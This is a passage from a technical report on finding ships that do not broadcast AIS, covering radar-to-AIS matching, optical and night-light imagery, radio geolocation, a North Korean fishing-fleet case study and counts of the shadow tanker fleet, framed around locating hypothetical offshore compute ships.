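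A government could also try to jam the radar. Miranda and colleagues report that radio interference once affected about 20 percent of Sentinel-1's data, and that better processing has cut this to under 1 percent. Persistent jamming still spoils images in some sensitive areas. But jamming would be a poor way to hide a ship on an ocean with little other radio interference, because it appears in the image and shows roughly where to look.

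### Matching ships to broadcasts

Analysts must compare a radar image with AIS tracks to find out which ships in it are dark. This is difficult because AIS positions rarely come from the same moment as the image. The nearest AIS position may be minutes or hours old, and in a busy area several ships in the image could match it.

The first step is to work out where each broadcasting ship was when the satellite took the image. A simple way is to draw a straight line between the ship's positions before and after the image. Kroodsma and colleagues did better by studying how ships really move. They took a year of AIS data, about 10 billion positions, and checked, for example, where every tug moving at 10 knots was ten minutes later. From this data they made 1,296 maps of probable positions for different vessel types, speeds and time intervals. For each ship, the method gives an area of likely positions,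 which is small if the last message came a minute before the image and large if it came hours before.

The second step corrects for the ship's motion. SAR software works out where an object lies along the satellite's path from the frequency of its echo. A ship moving towards or away from the satellite changes that frequency through the Doppler effect, so the software draws it in the wrong place. The size of the shift is roughly

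distance to the ship × (ship's speed along the line of sight ÷ satellite's speed).

Sentinel-1 is about 830 kilometres from the ship it is imaging and travels at about 7,500 metres a second. A ship sailing directly away from the radar at 12 knots moves at 6.2 metres a second, but only about 3.5 metres a second of that is along the radar's slanting line of sight. Its image therefore shifts by 830,000 × 3.5 ÷ 7,500, or about 390 metres. The image of a ship sailing parallel to the satellite's path hardly shifts.

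Next, the software scores every possible pair of a detection and a track. Paolo and colleagues multiplied three numbers: the probability density of the ship being at that spot, the likelihood that the radar would have detected a ship of its size there, and a factor for how well its known length matches the length in the image. The software accepts the best-scoring pair, removes that detection and track from the list, and repeats this until no remaining pair scores above a cutoff. *Satellite Imagery and AI* (2023) describes a simpler method used by Skylight, a free ocean-monitoring platform. It ignores length and chooses the set of pairs with the smallest total distance.

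A small invented example shows why length is worth including. A satellite flying north and looking east takes an image at 06:00. AIS data contain two tracks, with positions measured in kilometres from a reference point:

- A 180-metre tanker is sailing east at 12 knots. It was at the reference point at 05:50 and 7.4 km east of it at 06:10, so at 06:00 it was 3.7 km east. Because it is moving away from the satellite, its image should shift about 0.4 km south.
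- A 40-metre fishing vessel is moving slowly north. Its positions at 05:30 and 06:30 put it 10 km east and 5 km north at 06:00, with almost no shift.

The radar image contains three detections. Detection A is 170 metres long, at 3.8 km east and 0.5 km south. Detection B is 50 metres long, at 9.2 km east and 4.4 km north. Detection C is 150 metres long, at 10.3 km east and 5.3 km north.

A simple location score is exp(−d²/2s²), where *d* is the distance between the expected and detected positions, and *s* is 0.5 km for the tanker and 1 km for the fishing vessel, whose AIS positions are further apart in time. The length score is 1 if the lengths roughly agree and 0.01 if they clearly don't.

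| Pair | Distance | Location score | Length score | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanker and A | 0.14 km | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 |
| Fishing vessel and B | 1.0 km | 0.61 | 1 | 0.61 |
| Fishing vessel and C | 0.42 km | 0.91 | 0.01 | 0.009 |

The other three pairs are more than 7 km apart and score almost zero. The software matches the tanker to A and the fishing vessel to B, which leaves C, a 150-metre ship that was not broadcasting. Matching by distance alone would have paired the fishing vessel with C and left B unmatched, so the analyst would have searched for a 50-metre boat instead.

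### Where to put the cutoff

If the cutoff for accepting a match is too low, the software will match dark ships to other ships' broadcasts, and if it is too high, broadcasting ships will look dark. Kroodsma and colleagues derived a rule that the software should accept a match only if the detection is more likely to be a broadcasting ship than a dark ship or a false alarm. The right cutoff is therefore higher in waters with many dark ships.

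Kroodsma and colleagues tried the method on 24 images of tuna-fishing grounds in the Indian and Pacific oceans, taken by the Canadian satellite RADARSAT-2. The images contained 493 vessels, of which 391 matched a broadcast and 102 did not. About 2 percent of the likely matches were ambiguous. After allowing for small boats that the radar missed, they estimated that there were 172 dark vessels in the Indian Ocean images and 19 in the Pacific ones. They also had to exclude signals from more than 900 AIS transmitters attached to fishing lines.

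Paolo and colleagues set their cutoff differently. They estimated that the radar should have detected broadcasting vessels 17 million times over the study, and chose the cutoff that produced 17 million matches. This makes the totals about right, but individual matches may still be wrong, so an investigator who cares about one ship should check its match by hand.

Analysts can also use radar images to check for spoofing, but Kroodsma and colleagues' images missed four large ships, which is a reason to check a second image before calling a broadcast position false. Matching also tests only whether some broadcast fits a detection, so a compute ship that broadcast its true position under another ship's name would match and no longer be a suspect.

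### How many ships are missing from public tracking

Paolo and colleagues applied these methods to the world's coastal waters from 2017 to 2021. They processed about 750,000 radar images and 53 billion AIS positions. The images covered just over 15 percent of the ocean, where more than 75 percent of industrial activity takes place. The software detected vessels 23.1 million times, equivalent to about 63,300 vessels at any moment.

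Paolo and colleagues found that 72 to 76 percent of industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking data, compared with 21 to 30 percent of transport and energy vessels. These figures are ranges because radar can't directly show whether a ship is a fishing vessel. A neural network was used to classify each ship based on its length and maps of its surroundings, including water depth, distance from port, temperature and normal traffic. It was right about 90 percent of the time on test data. The network classified 77 percent of the untracked vessels as fishing boats when the researchers assumed that two-thirds of vessels were fishing boats, and 63 percent when they assumed one-third.

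The radar maps revealed fishing that earlier maps had missed. AIS data had suggested that European countries did more than ten times as much fishing in their Mediterranean waters as African countries did, but the radar showed roughly equal numbers of fishing vessels in European and African waters. The densest fishing in the world from 2017 to 2019 was off the west coast of North Korea, where previous maps had shown little. It peaked each May, when China bans fishing in its own waters, and fell by 85 percent when North Korea closed its border during the pandemic.

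An unmatched detection does not prove that a crew switched off its transponder. Paolo and colleagues think that many of the untracked transport and energy vessels may have been broadcasting, because most of them were in Asian waters where satellites receive AIS poorly. On every other continent, fewer than 20 percent of transport and energy vessels were missing from public tracking data. But the radar missed most very small boats, which seldom carry AIS, so the true share of untracked vessels of all sizes is probably higher than measured.

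More recent estimates of the dark share are lower. *Dark fleet emissions model*, from the Environmental Markets Lab (emLab) at the University of California, Santa Barbara, uses an updated version of the same radar data to estimate ships' emissions. It matches 62 percent of fishing detections and about 85 percent of non-fishing detections to an AIS broadcast, which leaves 38 percent and about 15 percent dark. Larger vessels match more often than smaller ones. Some of the drop in the dark share comes from cleaner data and a revised matching cutoff, and some probably comes from wider use of AIS and better receivers, so not all of it can be attributed to ships becoming more honest.

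This helps anyone looking for a compute ship, but a search could still turn up many unmatched vessels. Suppose a ship has been silent for six hours and could be anywhere in a circle of 56,000 square kilometres. At the average density that Paolo and colleagues found, the circle would contain about 65 vessels, roughly 30 of them not matched to a broadcast. Most of the 30 would be small fishing boats, which an analyst could rule out by length. After a day of silence, the circle would have grown to contain about 500 unmatched vessels.

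### Dark vessels in protected waters

Two 2025 papers in *Science* used Global Fishing Watch's radar data to look for industrial fishing in marine protected areas, and their results seem contradictory at first. *Global patterns and drivers of untracked industrial fishing* (Seguin, Le Manach and colleagues) found industrial fishing vessels in 47 percent of coastal protected areas between 2022 and 2024. Public tracking missed 67 percent of the detections. *Little-to-no industrial fishing occurs in fully and highly protected marine areas* (Raynor, Orofino and colleagues) found an average of only one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres in these areas, a ninth of the density in unprotected coastal waters.

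Raynor and colleagues counted vessels in 455 areas that ban industrial fishing outright. Seguin and colleagues studied thousands of areas of every kind, many of which allow industrial fishing, as Beckwith explains in *Two studies reveal global patterns of industrial fishing across marine protected areas*. Seguin's team also found that an area's size and remoteness predicted fishing better than its official category did. Governments may have put some of the strictest areas where few boats wanted to fish, a possibility that one of Raynor's co-authors also raises.

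Both papers show how much AIS misses. UC Santa Barbara's *Satellites show that strictly protected marine areas exclude industrial fishing* reports that AIS data lacked almost 90 percent of the fishing vessels that radar detected in the areas Raynor and colleagues studied. A radar detection doesn't show that a vessel was fishing, because it might have been passing through. Seguin and Mouillot's *Most industrial fishing in marine protected areas goes unmonitored* offers evidence that the vessels weren't just passing through, because areas with more radar detections also had more hours of fishing, as estimated from AIS data.

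Some of these waters have only one fishing vessel per 20,000 square kilometres, so a single unmatched ship would stand out there, whereas off the Chinese coast it would be one of thousands. A compute ship's crew would therefore have good reason to avoid empty water that satellites image regularly.

### Estimating tonnage from a radar image

An analyst who finds a ship that isn't broadcasting needs to know its gross tonnage to judge whether it should be. *SAR Vessel Detection and Gross Tonnage Estimation from Heterogeneous Datasets* (Paltrinieri, Diecidue and colleagues, July 2026) describes software that estimates tonnage from the radar image. A neural network first predicts the ship's length, width and type. A second program looks up ships with similar dimensions in a table of about 8,000 vessels and estimates the tonnage from theirs.

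The second stage works well on its own, with an average error of 14 percent when Paltrinieri and colleagues gave it the true dimensions of ships in a small test set. The error rose to 58 percent when they gave it dimensions that the network had predicted from 10-metre radar images. The network's length and width estimates were each off by about 18 percent, and such errors grow when converted to gross tonnage because it measures volume. If every dimension is overestimated by 18 percent, the volume is overestimated by 64 percent (1.18³ ≈ 1.64).

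An error of that size makes the method unreliable for a trawler near the threshold of 300 gross tonnage. It matters much less for a ship of 10,000 gross tonnage, which would be far above the threshold even if the estimate were half the true value. Vessel type is a bigger problem for a compute ship, because the network covers only general cargo ships, bulk carriers and fishing vessels. A tonnage estimate also can't show that a barge is exempt for lack of an engine.

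### Moored barges and other fixed structures

Software that looks for ships usually discards fixed objects, so it may miss a barge that stays in one place. Paolo and colleagues removed fixed objects from their ship data, which they say also removed vessels anchored for a long time. Skylight's software compares overlapping images from different dates and learns to ignore whatever hasn't moved, according to Ai2's *Machine Learning Model*.

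Paolo and colleagues built a separate dataset of fixed objects by stacking all the radar images of a place from a six-month period and taking the median brightness of each pixel. This removes passing ships, which are bright in one image out of many, and keeps structures such as oil platforms, which are bright in all of them. Stacking also smooths out the waves, which makes faint structures easier to find. The team repeated this for every month, so a new structure would appear as a new bright spot in the series. Another neural network, which also used optical images, sorted the spots into oil structures, wind turbines, other structures and noise, and was right 98.9 percent of the time on test data.

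There were about 28,000 offshore structures by the end of 2021. Wind turbines in the main wind-farm regions made up 48 percent, and oil structures in the main oil regions made up 38 percent. A compute barge would probably be grouped with the rest, which include piers, fish farms and power lines. Global Fishing Watch says its public map labels structures as oil, wind or unknown, so an analyst would have to compare each new "unknown" with permits and nautical charts.

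Slow detection is a serious weakness of this method. A moored barge shows up in the median image only after it has been in more than half of the images in the stack, which takes about three months with a six-month stack. A 90-day training run could be almost over by then. Shorter stacks would reveal the barge sooner but would also show more ships that had only stopped for a while.

Meanwhile, the barge may already have disappeared from the ship data. An earlier emLab filter treated a detection as fixed if it recurred at least three times within 100 metres over six months. With an image every six days, a barge could meet that condition 12 days after its first detection. For the next two or three months, it would be in neither the filtered ship data nor the structure data. Global Fishing Watch's current dataset marks repeated detections so that analysts can retrieve them, and these are a good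 starting point in a search for a moored compute ship. A ship on a single anchor is harder to classify. It swings with the wind and tide, perhaps by several hundred metres, so it may stay in the ship data.

The structure data also have gaps. A 2026 correction to the boundary between land and sea removed from the data some oil platforms and wind turbines that the system had detected. Global Fishing Watch lists the losses in *Ocean-Land Mask Update in our Synthetic Aperture Radar Data Pipeline Solved* and promises a complete rebuild. Paolo and colleagues left out a 1-kilometre strip along the coast, so their data would not show a barge at a quay.

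### What radar covers now

ESA retired Sentinel-1A on 29 June 2026, after 12 years. Its replacements, Sentinel-1C and 1D, now orbit on opposite sides of the Earth, according to ESA's *Time to say goodbye to Sentinel-1A* (2026). Global Fishing Watch has since moved its ship detection to the new pair.

Each satellite repeats its path every 12 days, so together the two repeat it every six. The revisit time, between usable images of the same place, can be shorter because neighbouring paths overlap and the satellites pass in both directions. ESA's *Geographical Coverage* gives revisit times of three days at the equator, less than one day in the Arctic, and one to three days over Europe, Canada and the main shipping routes. These are design figures for two satellites, and not every place is imaged that often. According to Alaska Satellite Facility's *Sentinel-1 Mission*, six-day imaging is for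 areas of particular interest, including Europe.

Both new satellites also carry AIS receivers. If a receiver picks up a ship's broadcast while the radar is imaging the same water, analysts hardly need to interpolate the ship's track. Miranda and colleagues say the receivers have so far collected data only on passes over Europe and a wide area around Africa.

Sentinel-1 leaves most of the open ocean unimaged. Each satellite can use its wide, detailed modes for only about 30 minutes of a 99-minute orbit, and ESA uses that time mainly for land, ice and coastal waters. According to the Alaska Satellite Facility, the satellites normally use wave mode over the open ocean, which images separate 20-kilometre patches for studying waves. Paolo and colleagues accepted this gap because most industrial activity is near the coast and 60 to 90 percent of fishing vessels far from shore use AIS. Neither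 reason applies to a crew that wants to avoid detection. ESA plans its imaging in advance and publishes the results, so the crew could choose waters that Sentinel-1 rarely covers.

Commercial satellites can fill the gap if somebody decides where to point them. Kroodsma and colleagues ordered RADARSAT-2 images in a ship-detection mode with pixels of about 40 metres and a strip more than 400 kilometres wide. They calculated that 70 such images a week, a small part of the satellite's capacity, would cover half of the world's longline tuna fishing. Longline vessels gather in known places, but a compute ship would have no reason to stay there. The study's 24 images covered almost 1.2 million square kilometres, or about 50,000 each, and at that rate covering the entire ocean once would take around 7,000 images. Old images could also help an investigator trace where a suspicious ship had been. The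 Canadian company MDA has given Global Fishing Watch access to 14 years of RADARSAT-2 images, nearly a million in all.

Companies such as ICEYE, Capella Space and Umbra operate smaller radar satellites that can show details of a metre or less. Their sharpest images cover only a few kilometres of sea, which makes them poor for searching. They are useful for cueing, which means using a coarse detection to point a sharper sensor or a patrol at the same ship. A large enough fleet can also image a chosen spot several times a day.

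A radar detection can cue a satellite to photograph a moving ship only if the data arrives the same day. ESA aims to deliver radar data to European government services within an hour of the image being taken. By then, a ship moving at 12 knots could be anywhere in a circle of about 1,600 square kilometres, which a few commercial images might cover. Global Fishing Watch's public detections are about five days old, so outside researchers can use them to find a barge that stays put or to study a ship's past, but not to locate a moving ship for a photograph.

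## Classifying unmatched ships with optical images, night lights and radio signals

A radar detection with no matching broadcast gives a searcher a position and a rough length. A 150-metre ship could be a bulk carrier, a factory trawler or a floating power plant, and Sentinel-1's images are too coarse to show which. Other satellites can narrow down the possibilities by photographing the ship, recording its lights at night or picking up its radar and radio transmissions.

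### Photographs at 10 metres, 3 metres and 30 centimetres

The detail visible in a photograph depends mainly on how much sea each pixel covers. Suppose a ship is 150 metres long and 25 metres wide and carries standard 40-foot containers on deck.

| Pixel size | The ship, in pixels | One container, in pixels |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 15 × 2.5 | about 1 × 0.2 |
| 3 m | 50 × 8 | 4 × 0.8 |
| 50 cm | 300 × 50 | 24 × 5 |
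| 30 cm | 500 × 83 | 41 × 8 |

ESA's Sentinel-2 satellites photograph coastal waters about every five days, at around 10:30 a.m. local time. Their free 10-metre images show a ship's outline and, if it is moving, its wake. According to Wei's *Sentinel-2 Vessel Detections*, Global Fishing Watch's software can estimate a ship's length, speed and heading from these images, but it probably overestimates the length of boats under 30 metres. Its speed estimates can distinguish a stationary ship from a fast one, but not a ship moving at 2.6 knots from one moving at 3.7. If a large ship has no wake, the software may mistake the stern for the bow. A second neural network sorts detections into fishing vessels, other vessels and things that aren't vessels. Wei called its results preliminary in July 2025. Even a perfect version would put a compute ship in the same class as tankers and ferries.

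The American company Planet runs a large fleet of small satellites that take images at 3-metre resolution, which often lets analysts see what a ship is doing. Global Fishing Watch's *Partnering with Planet to bring coastal waters and small vessels into focus* gives examples such as trawlers trailing plumes of sediment and ships lying side by side to exchange goods or crew. A compute ship taking on fuel at sea might show up in the same way. The images also reveal boats as short as 5 metres. During a two-day lobster season in the Florida Keys, using Sentinel-2 images alone would have undercounted boats by a factor of about 10.

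The sharpest commercial satellite images have pixels of 30 to 50 centimetres. At that resolution, an analyst can count cranes, hatches, funnels and containers, and compare the deck with photographs of known ships. This is usually enough to identify the type of ship, and sometimes the individual ship. The IMO number won't be legible, because its digits need only be 20 centimetres high and usually face sideways. The images also can't show what is below deck or inside a closed container.

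### What Global Fishing Watch added in 2025 and 2026

Global Fishing Watch put Sentinel-2 detections on its public map in July 2025. It now detects about three times as many vessels as in its earlier radar study and covers 30 percent more ocean, according to its *An AI Breakthrough in Ocean Monitoring*. Many of the additional vessels are small or made of wood or fibreglass, so detecting them wouldn't help much in a search for a compute ship, but coverage close to land would help more. The radar data left out a strip along the coast, while the new software works up to the shoreline, according to Global Fishing Watch's *Vessel detections from Sentinel 2* (2025). It could therefore detect a compute barge at a quay. Each detection on the map comes with a picture of the surrounding square kilometre, which anyone can check.

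The dataset's delay has also fallen from the 14 days it was in August 2025. Global Fishing Watch's *Our work* now lists a delay of up to 72 hours through the data interface, although a shortage of computing resources briefly stopped updates after 10 November 2026. Skylight's delay for Sentinel-2 is about five hours, according to *Satellite Imagery and AI*.

Planet collects more than 20 million square kilometres of ocean imagery a day, and Global Fishing Watch processes about 2 million of them, or roughly half a percent of the ocean. It chose the area based on where Sentinel-2 had found vessels. This gives it images of most coastal waters at 3-metre resolution every one to three weeks, according to Global Fishing Watch's *A Research Roadmap* (2026). In its *Message from the CEO*, Global Fishing Watch promised to release this work publicly in 2026.

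The roadmap also describes software, still in development, that would recognise individual ships from their appearance even when they aren't broadcasting. The researchers have more than 100 million detections and hope to learn more about the shadow fleet. The software could eventually identify a converted tanker that satellites had photographed many times under its old name. It would be less useful against a newly built barge that had never been photographed.

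As with the radar data, some of the standard filters could remove a moored compute barge. For a very clean dataset, Wei suggests keeping only detections with an estimated speed above 2 knots. The public map's filter removes detections very close to known structures, so it could remove a barge beside an oil platform.

The cutoff for AIS matches again depends on the purpose. On the map, a main matching score above 0.001 generally counts as reliable, but Wei recommends using a score below 0.00001 to find ships that were definitely not broadcasting.

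### Cloud, darkness and knowing where to aim

Optical satellites need daylight and clear skies. If Sentinel-2 passes over a moored barge every five days and the sky is clear one time in three, the chance of cloud on all 18 passes in 90 days is (2/3)¹⁸, or about 0.07 percent. Cloud can last for weeks, so the real chance would be higher, but a barge that stayed put near the coast would probably appear in at least one clear image. A ship far from shore might never appear, because Sentinel-2 mostly images land and coastal waters.

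Detection software also sometimes mistakes small pieces of cloud for ships. After Skylight released its Sentinel-2 software, its developers found that it made the same mistake with patches of sargassum, a floating seaweed, in the Caribbean.

The satellites with 30-centimetre pixels photograph only the places customers order. A typical image is about 13 kilometres wide and covers about 170 square kilometres. After Skylight's five-hour delay, a 12-knot ship could be anywhere within an area of about 39,000 square kilometres. Using a free image to decide where to take a sharp one therefore works best for ships that are anchored, drifting or following a predictable route. A compute ship that has reached its working position may well be one of them.

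### Finding ships by their lights

VIIRS is a sensor on three American weather satellites. Its designers meant it to record moonlit clouds, but it is sensitive enough to detect the lights of a single boat. According to Skylight's *Night Lights*, each satellite images the whole world every night, in strips 3,000 kilometres wide, between about 1 and 4 in the morning local time. The satellites follow one another, so they may detect the same ship several times in a few hours and roughly show its course. Skylight usually has the detections within two and a half hours, and in 2026 Global Fishing Watch added them to its map.

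Each pixel is 750 metres across, so even a very large ship is just a bright dot, and two ships side by side look like one. A common way to find these dots is to subtract the median brightness of each block of nine pixels from the brightness of its middle pixel. One bright pixel hardly changes the median, so a ship's light remains after the subtraction, while the smooth glow of the sea mostly cancels out.

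Many of the remaining dots aren't ships. Lightning leaves horizontal stripes, and gas flares are recognisable because they also glow in an infrared band where ships' lamps don't. High-energy particles often hit the sensor over the South Atlantic, producing bright spots with no light source beneath them. Skylight's software filters these out, then uses a neural network to check the rest. The Earth Observation Group at the Colorado School of Mines, which runs an older detection service, blanks out South America and nearby waters in its global data.

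A ship's brightness at night gives some indication of its type. Analysts measure brightness as radiance, in nanowatts per square centimetre per steradian (a unit of solid angle). Park, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Illuminating dark fishing fleets in North Korea*, found that around the Korean peninsula, lights above 1,000 of these units came mostly from large Chinese squid boats, which use lamps to attract squid. Lights between 50 and 1,000 came from South Korean or Chinese boats, and those below 50 came mostly from small North Korean ones.

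A cargo ship doesn't need to light up the water, so it would normally be at the dim end of this scale, along with the small squid boats. No single radiance therefore separates cargo ships from fishing vessels. A very bright light is probably a fishing vessel, but a dim one could be almost anything, including a false detection. Global Fishing Watch's *New Techniques Reveal Fishing Vessel Identities in the Dark of Night* recommends a minimum of 10 units for users who want to be more confident that a light is a vessel.

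Just over a fifth of the 31.5 million VIIRS detections from 2017 to 2021 matched an AIS broadcast. Analysts often classify the others by the ships around them. If the identified lights in a cluster are squid boats, they assume the rest are too. This is sensible for estimating the size of a fleet, but a compute ship with bright deck lights could wait at the edge of a squid fleet and pass for part of it.

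Bright patches of moonlit cloud can look like boats. Around the full moon, Skylight therefore discards detections under cloud, and so misses real ships too. On darker nights it can detect lights through cloud, although the cloud spreads them out. Near the poles, summer nights don't get dark enough for the method to work.

VIIRS can't detect a ship that has switched off its lights. It also misses many fishing vessels with dim lights, according to Global Fishing Watch's *How can I interpret night light detections (VIIRS) data in the map?* International collision rules require navigation lights at night, and an anchored ship of 100 metres or more must also light its decks. A crew hiding a compute ship could ignore these rules but would risk a collision.

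If the crew followed the rules on lighting the ship, satellite detections of its lights might eventually build up a record of its position. *Discovering Hidden Offshore Lighting Structures with Multiyear Low-Light Imaging Satellite Data*, by Elvidge, Ghosh and colleagues, reports that adding up years of VIIRS detections unexpectedly revealed lit platforms, shipping lanes and anchorages that nobody had noticed in the nightly data. A barge moored for three months would leave a much shorter record, but the barge would be in the same place every night.

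### Locating a ship from its radio signals

A ship with its AIS off may still use a navigation radar or a satellite phone. Satellites can pick up these transmissions day or night in any weather, and analysts can work out where they came from, a technique called RF geolocation.

If two satellites are flying 100 kilometres apart on the same path, and a ship about 800 kilometres to one side emits a radar pulse, the pulse usually reaches one satellite slightly before the other. Multiplying the time difference by the speed of light gives the difference between the ship's distances from the two satellites, which places the ship somewhere on a curve across the sea. Moving the ship 1 kilometre in the satellites' direction of travel would change the time difference by only about 0.4 millionths of a second, so the satellites need extremely accurate clocks.

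The frequencies give a second curve. Each satellite moves at about 7.5 kilometres a second, and the Doppler effect shifts the frequency it receives by an amount that depends on the ship's direction. Many navigation radars transmit at about 9.4 gigahertz. In this example, the two satellites would receive frequencies about 29,000 hertz apart, and moving the ship 1 kilometre farther from their path would change that difference by roughly 30 hertz. The ship is at one of the two points where the curves cross. The other point is its mirror image on the opposite side of the path, which a third satellite flying off to one side can rule out.

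The same method works for satellite phones, but many of them transmit at about 1.6 gigahertz, where moving the ship 1 kilometre changes the frequency difference by only about 5 hertz. The satellites also have fewer signals to measure if the crew rarely uses the phone.

*Pairing AIS with RF* (Grimm, Jongman and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the French company UnseenLabs. Its satellites locate a transmitter to within about 1 kilometre in the best conditions, cover up to 300,000 square kilometres in a pass and return about every three hours. A 1-kilometre error is small enough to aim an imaging satellite with 30-centimetre resolution, if the order is processed before the ship has moved far.

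Radar pulses don't contain a ship's name. Their characteristics may show that two detections came from the same transmitter, but an analyst has to pair the detections with AIS tracks or images to learn which ship carries it. A ship with several transmitters can also produce several detections at once.

### Pairing radio detections with AIS tracks

Grimm and colleagues compared ways of doing this pairing in November 2026. Companies don't publish their radio data, so the team made artificial detections from the AIS tracks of cargo ships off the United States. Every three to four hours along a track, they took a position and shifted it by a random error averaging 1 kilometre. This gave them 17,081 detections whose correct tracks they knew. For each detection, they kept as candidates only the tracks that passed within 6 kilometres and three hours of it. Almost two-thirds of the detections had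 only one candidate left, so the real test was matching the others, which had between two and nine.

The main method was a pair hidden Markov model, which biologists use to align genetic sequences. It scores every way of lining up the detection with the messages in a track and adds up the scores. A message can match only if it is within 2 kilometres and two minutes of the detection. The best version compares the total with what the model would give if no match were allowed.

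The team also tried a much simpler rule, which gives each track the score

distance ÷ 6 km + time difference ÷ 3 hours

at the point where this sum is smallest, and picks the track with the lowest score. Suppose one ship passed 0.5 kilometres from the detection, but 90 minutes earlier. Its score is 0.08 + 0.5 = 0.58. Another ship was 1.2 kilometres away three minutes earlier, so its score is 0.2 + 0.02 = 0.22. The rule picks the second ship, even though the first one's track came closer.

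The simple rule picked the right track for 90 percent of the 4,942 detections that had several candidates, compared with 86 percent for the best Markov model. Distance alone gave the right track for 63 percent, and random choice would have given it for 41 percent.

To test whether the methods could recognise dark ships, Grimm and colleagues hid the tracks of 204 of the 1,022 ships. Of the detections from these ships, 70 percent had no other track close enough to be a candidate match, so they were easy to recognise as dark. The rest were near broadcasting ships. When the team compared one of these with a detection from a broadcasting ship, the simple rule gave the broadcasting ship the better match about 90 percent of the time.

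Real data would probably produce worse results, because the artificial data had no missed detections or false alarms. The team also removed tracks with an average speed below 5 kilometres an hour and split tracks at gaps longer than about nine minutes. The test therefore provides little evidence about moored ships or ships that switch off their AIS mid-voyage. A moored compute barge doesn't need a navigation radar, so it might produce no radar detection to pair.

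### How four kinds of satellite data revealed a fleet off North Korea

Park and colleagues combined AIS, radar, optical images and night lights to count foreign fishing vessels in North Korean waters in 2017 and 2018. United Nations sanctions restricted foreign fishing there after September 2017. The South Korean Coast Guard had seen hundreds of vessels cross into the area, but only a fraction broadcast AIS. Inspections suggested that the vessels came from China.

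Most of the vessels were pair trawlers, which tow a net between them. Park and colleagues obtained 22 days of Planet images with 3-metre resolution and trained a neural network to recognise the pairs. They used its detections to aim satellites with 0.72-metre resolution, whose images confirmed that the vessels were pair trawlers. As another check, the team looked for vessels within 535 metres of each other in images from three radar satellites and compared their numbers and sizes with the optical results.

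The next largest group was squid boats 55 to 60 metres long, with up to 700 bulbs each. VIIRS could detect these easily, and the team again ordered sharper images to confirm what they were.

On 24 October 2017, a radar satellite and a VIIRS satellite passed over the region two hours apart. Only the radar detected the Chinese pair trawlers, which don't fish with bright lights. It missed the North Korean squid boats, which were wooden and 10 to 20 metres long, but VIIRS detected the 5 to 20 bulbs that lit each one.

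AIS data missed most of the vessels but supplied the best satellite evidence of where they came from. Park and colleagues matched 140 of the pair trawlers in Planet's images to AIS tracks, which led back to Chinese ports.

Cloud and incomplete coverage made most of the counts too low. Sentinel-1, for example, covered less than half of the study area. The team therefore used the highest count in each half-month as its estimate of how many vessels were active. For the number of distinct vessels, they arrived at these minimum figures:

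| | 2017 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Pair trawlers | 796 | 588 |
| Large squid boats | 108 | 130 |
| Total | 904 | 718 |

They estimated that these vessels spent 91,400 days fishing in 2017 and 67,300 in 2018. Those figures were 70 and 91 percent of estimates based on the South Korean Coast Guard's counts of vessels crossing the boundary, which is good agreement for two such different methods. They also estimated that the vessels caught more than 164,000 tonnes of squid, worth over $440 million, across the two years. This estimate is less certain because they assumed that the vessels caught squid at the same rate as smaller boats nearby.

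Park and colleagues detected the fleet and established what it was doing without identifying most of its vessels. Some may have had no registration, flag or licence, so there might have been no official identity to find. Establishing what a compute ship was doing would be much harder. The team already knew from inspections and photographs what the trawlers looked like, and hundreds of them worked in the same distinctive way. Nobody has a comparable collection of compute-ship images for training a neural network.

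### Choosing a sensor

| Sensor | What it shows | Area covered | Common reasons for failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-1 radar | Position and length | Mainly coastal waters, on a six-day repeat | No image planned |
| Sentinel-2, 10 m | Outline, length and wake | About a fifth of coastal waters a day | Cloud, darkness |
| Planet, 3 m | Shape and some activities | Over 20 million km² of ocean a day | Cloud, darkness, little coverage far from shore |
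| Tasked optical, 30 to 50 cm | Deck equipment and type of ship | About 170 km² in a 13 km square | Ship has moved, cloud, darkness |
| VIIRS | Position and brightness of lights | Whole world every night | Lights off, moonlit cloud |
| RF geolocation | Position and kind of transmitter | Up to 300,000 km² per pass | Ship not transmitting |

A searcher with an unmatched detection near the coast would sensibly start with archived Sentinel-2 images, which are free and show whether the ship was already there a week earlier. If it was, one newly ordered satellite image should be enough to identify its type.

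Far from shore, VIIRS and RF geolocation are better starting points because they cover more of the open ocean. Two hours after VIIRS detects a ship travelling at 12 knots, the ship could be anywhere in a circle of about 6,200 square kilometres. A single wide radar image can cover that circle and give a newer position for aiming an optical satellite. If the crew keeps the ship's lights and transmitters off, the searcher has to order radar images without a recent position or rely on an optical satellite happening to image the right place on a clear day.

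## Following a ship that hides its identity: the record of sanctions-evading tankers

Satellites can show where an unidentified ship is and roughly what type it is. Following it for weeks and working out its name are separate tasks, and the people with the most practice at them track tankers that carry sanctioned oil. Traders, insurers, journalists and governments have watched these tankers, known as the shadow fleet, closely since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, and their operators have good reasons to hide. The fleet offers more evidence than any other group of large ships on how long a ship can stay unidentified while someone is looking for it.

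### How big the shadow fleet is

Published counts run from fewer than 200 ships to about 1,900, mainly because the people counting include different ships.

KSE Institute, a research centre at the Kyiv School of Economics, counted 285 tankers that carried Russian oil in October 2026, of which 184 belonged to the shadow fleet (*Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker — November 2026*, 2026). The institute's *Russian Shadow Fleet Tracker June 2026* (Hilgenstock, Pavytska and colleagues, 2026) defines a shadow tanker as one with no registered owner, manager or flag in the G7 countries and their allies, and no cover from the International Group of P&I Clubs, whose members insure most of the world's large ships against spills and other liabilities.

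Commercial trackers give different counts of the worldwide dark fleet, which includes ships that carry Iranian oil. The monitoring group TankerTrackers.com put it at 1,468 vessels in early 2026, about three times its size in early 2022, according to the BBC. Lin (2025), in *FACTBOX*, reports S&P Global's count of 978 tankers, which excludes those under 27,000 deadweight tonnes (the weight a ship can carry). The Israeli analytics company Windward had identified around 1,900 dark-fleet ships by August 2025, according to Splash247's *Grey fleet grows faster than enforcement can keep up*.

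Governments list only the ships they have sanctioned. The European Union added 41 ships to its list in July 2026. Latvia's Ministry of Foreign Affairs put the new total at 673, but *EU's 21st sanctions package*, a summary by the law firm Reed Smith, put it at 692. The last entry on the list is number 692, so the other 19 may be ships that the EU removed without renumbering the rest.

| Who counted | Which ships | Total |
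|---|---|---|
| KSE Institute | Shadow tankers that carried Russian oil in October 2026 | 184 |
| European Union | Ships sanctioned over Russia, July 2026 | 673 or 692 |
| S&P Global | Tankers above 27,000 deadweight tonnes serving Russia, Iran or Venezuela, September 2025 | 978 |
| TankerTrackers.com | Shadow fleet worldwide, early 2026 | 1,468 |
| Windward | Dark fleet worldwide, August 2025 | about 1,900 |

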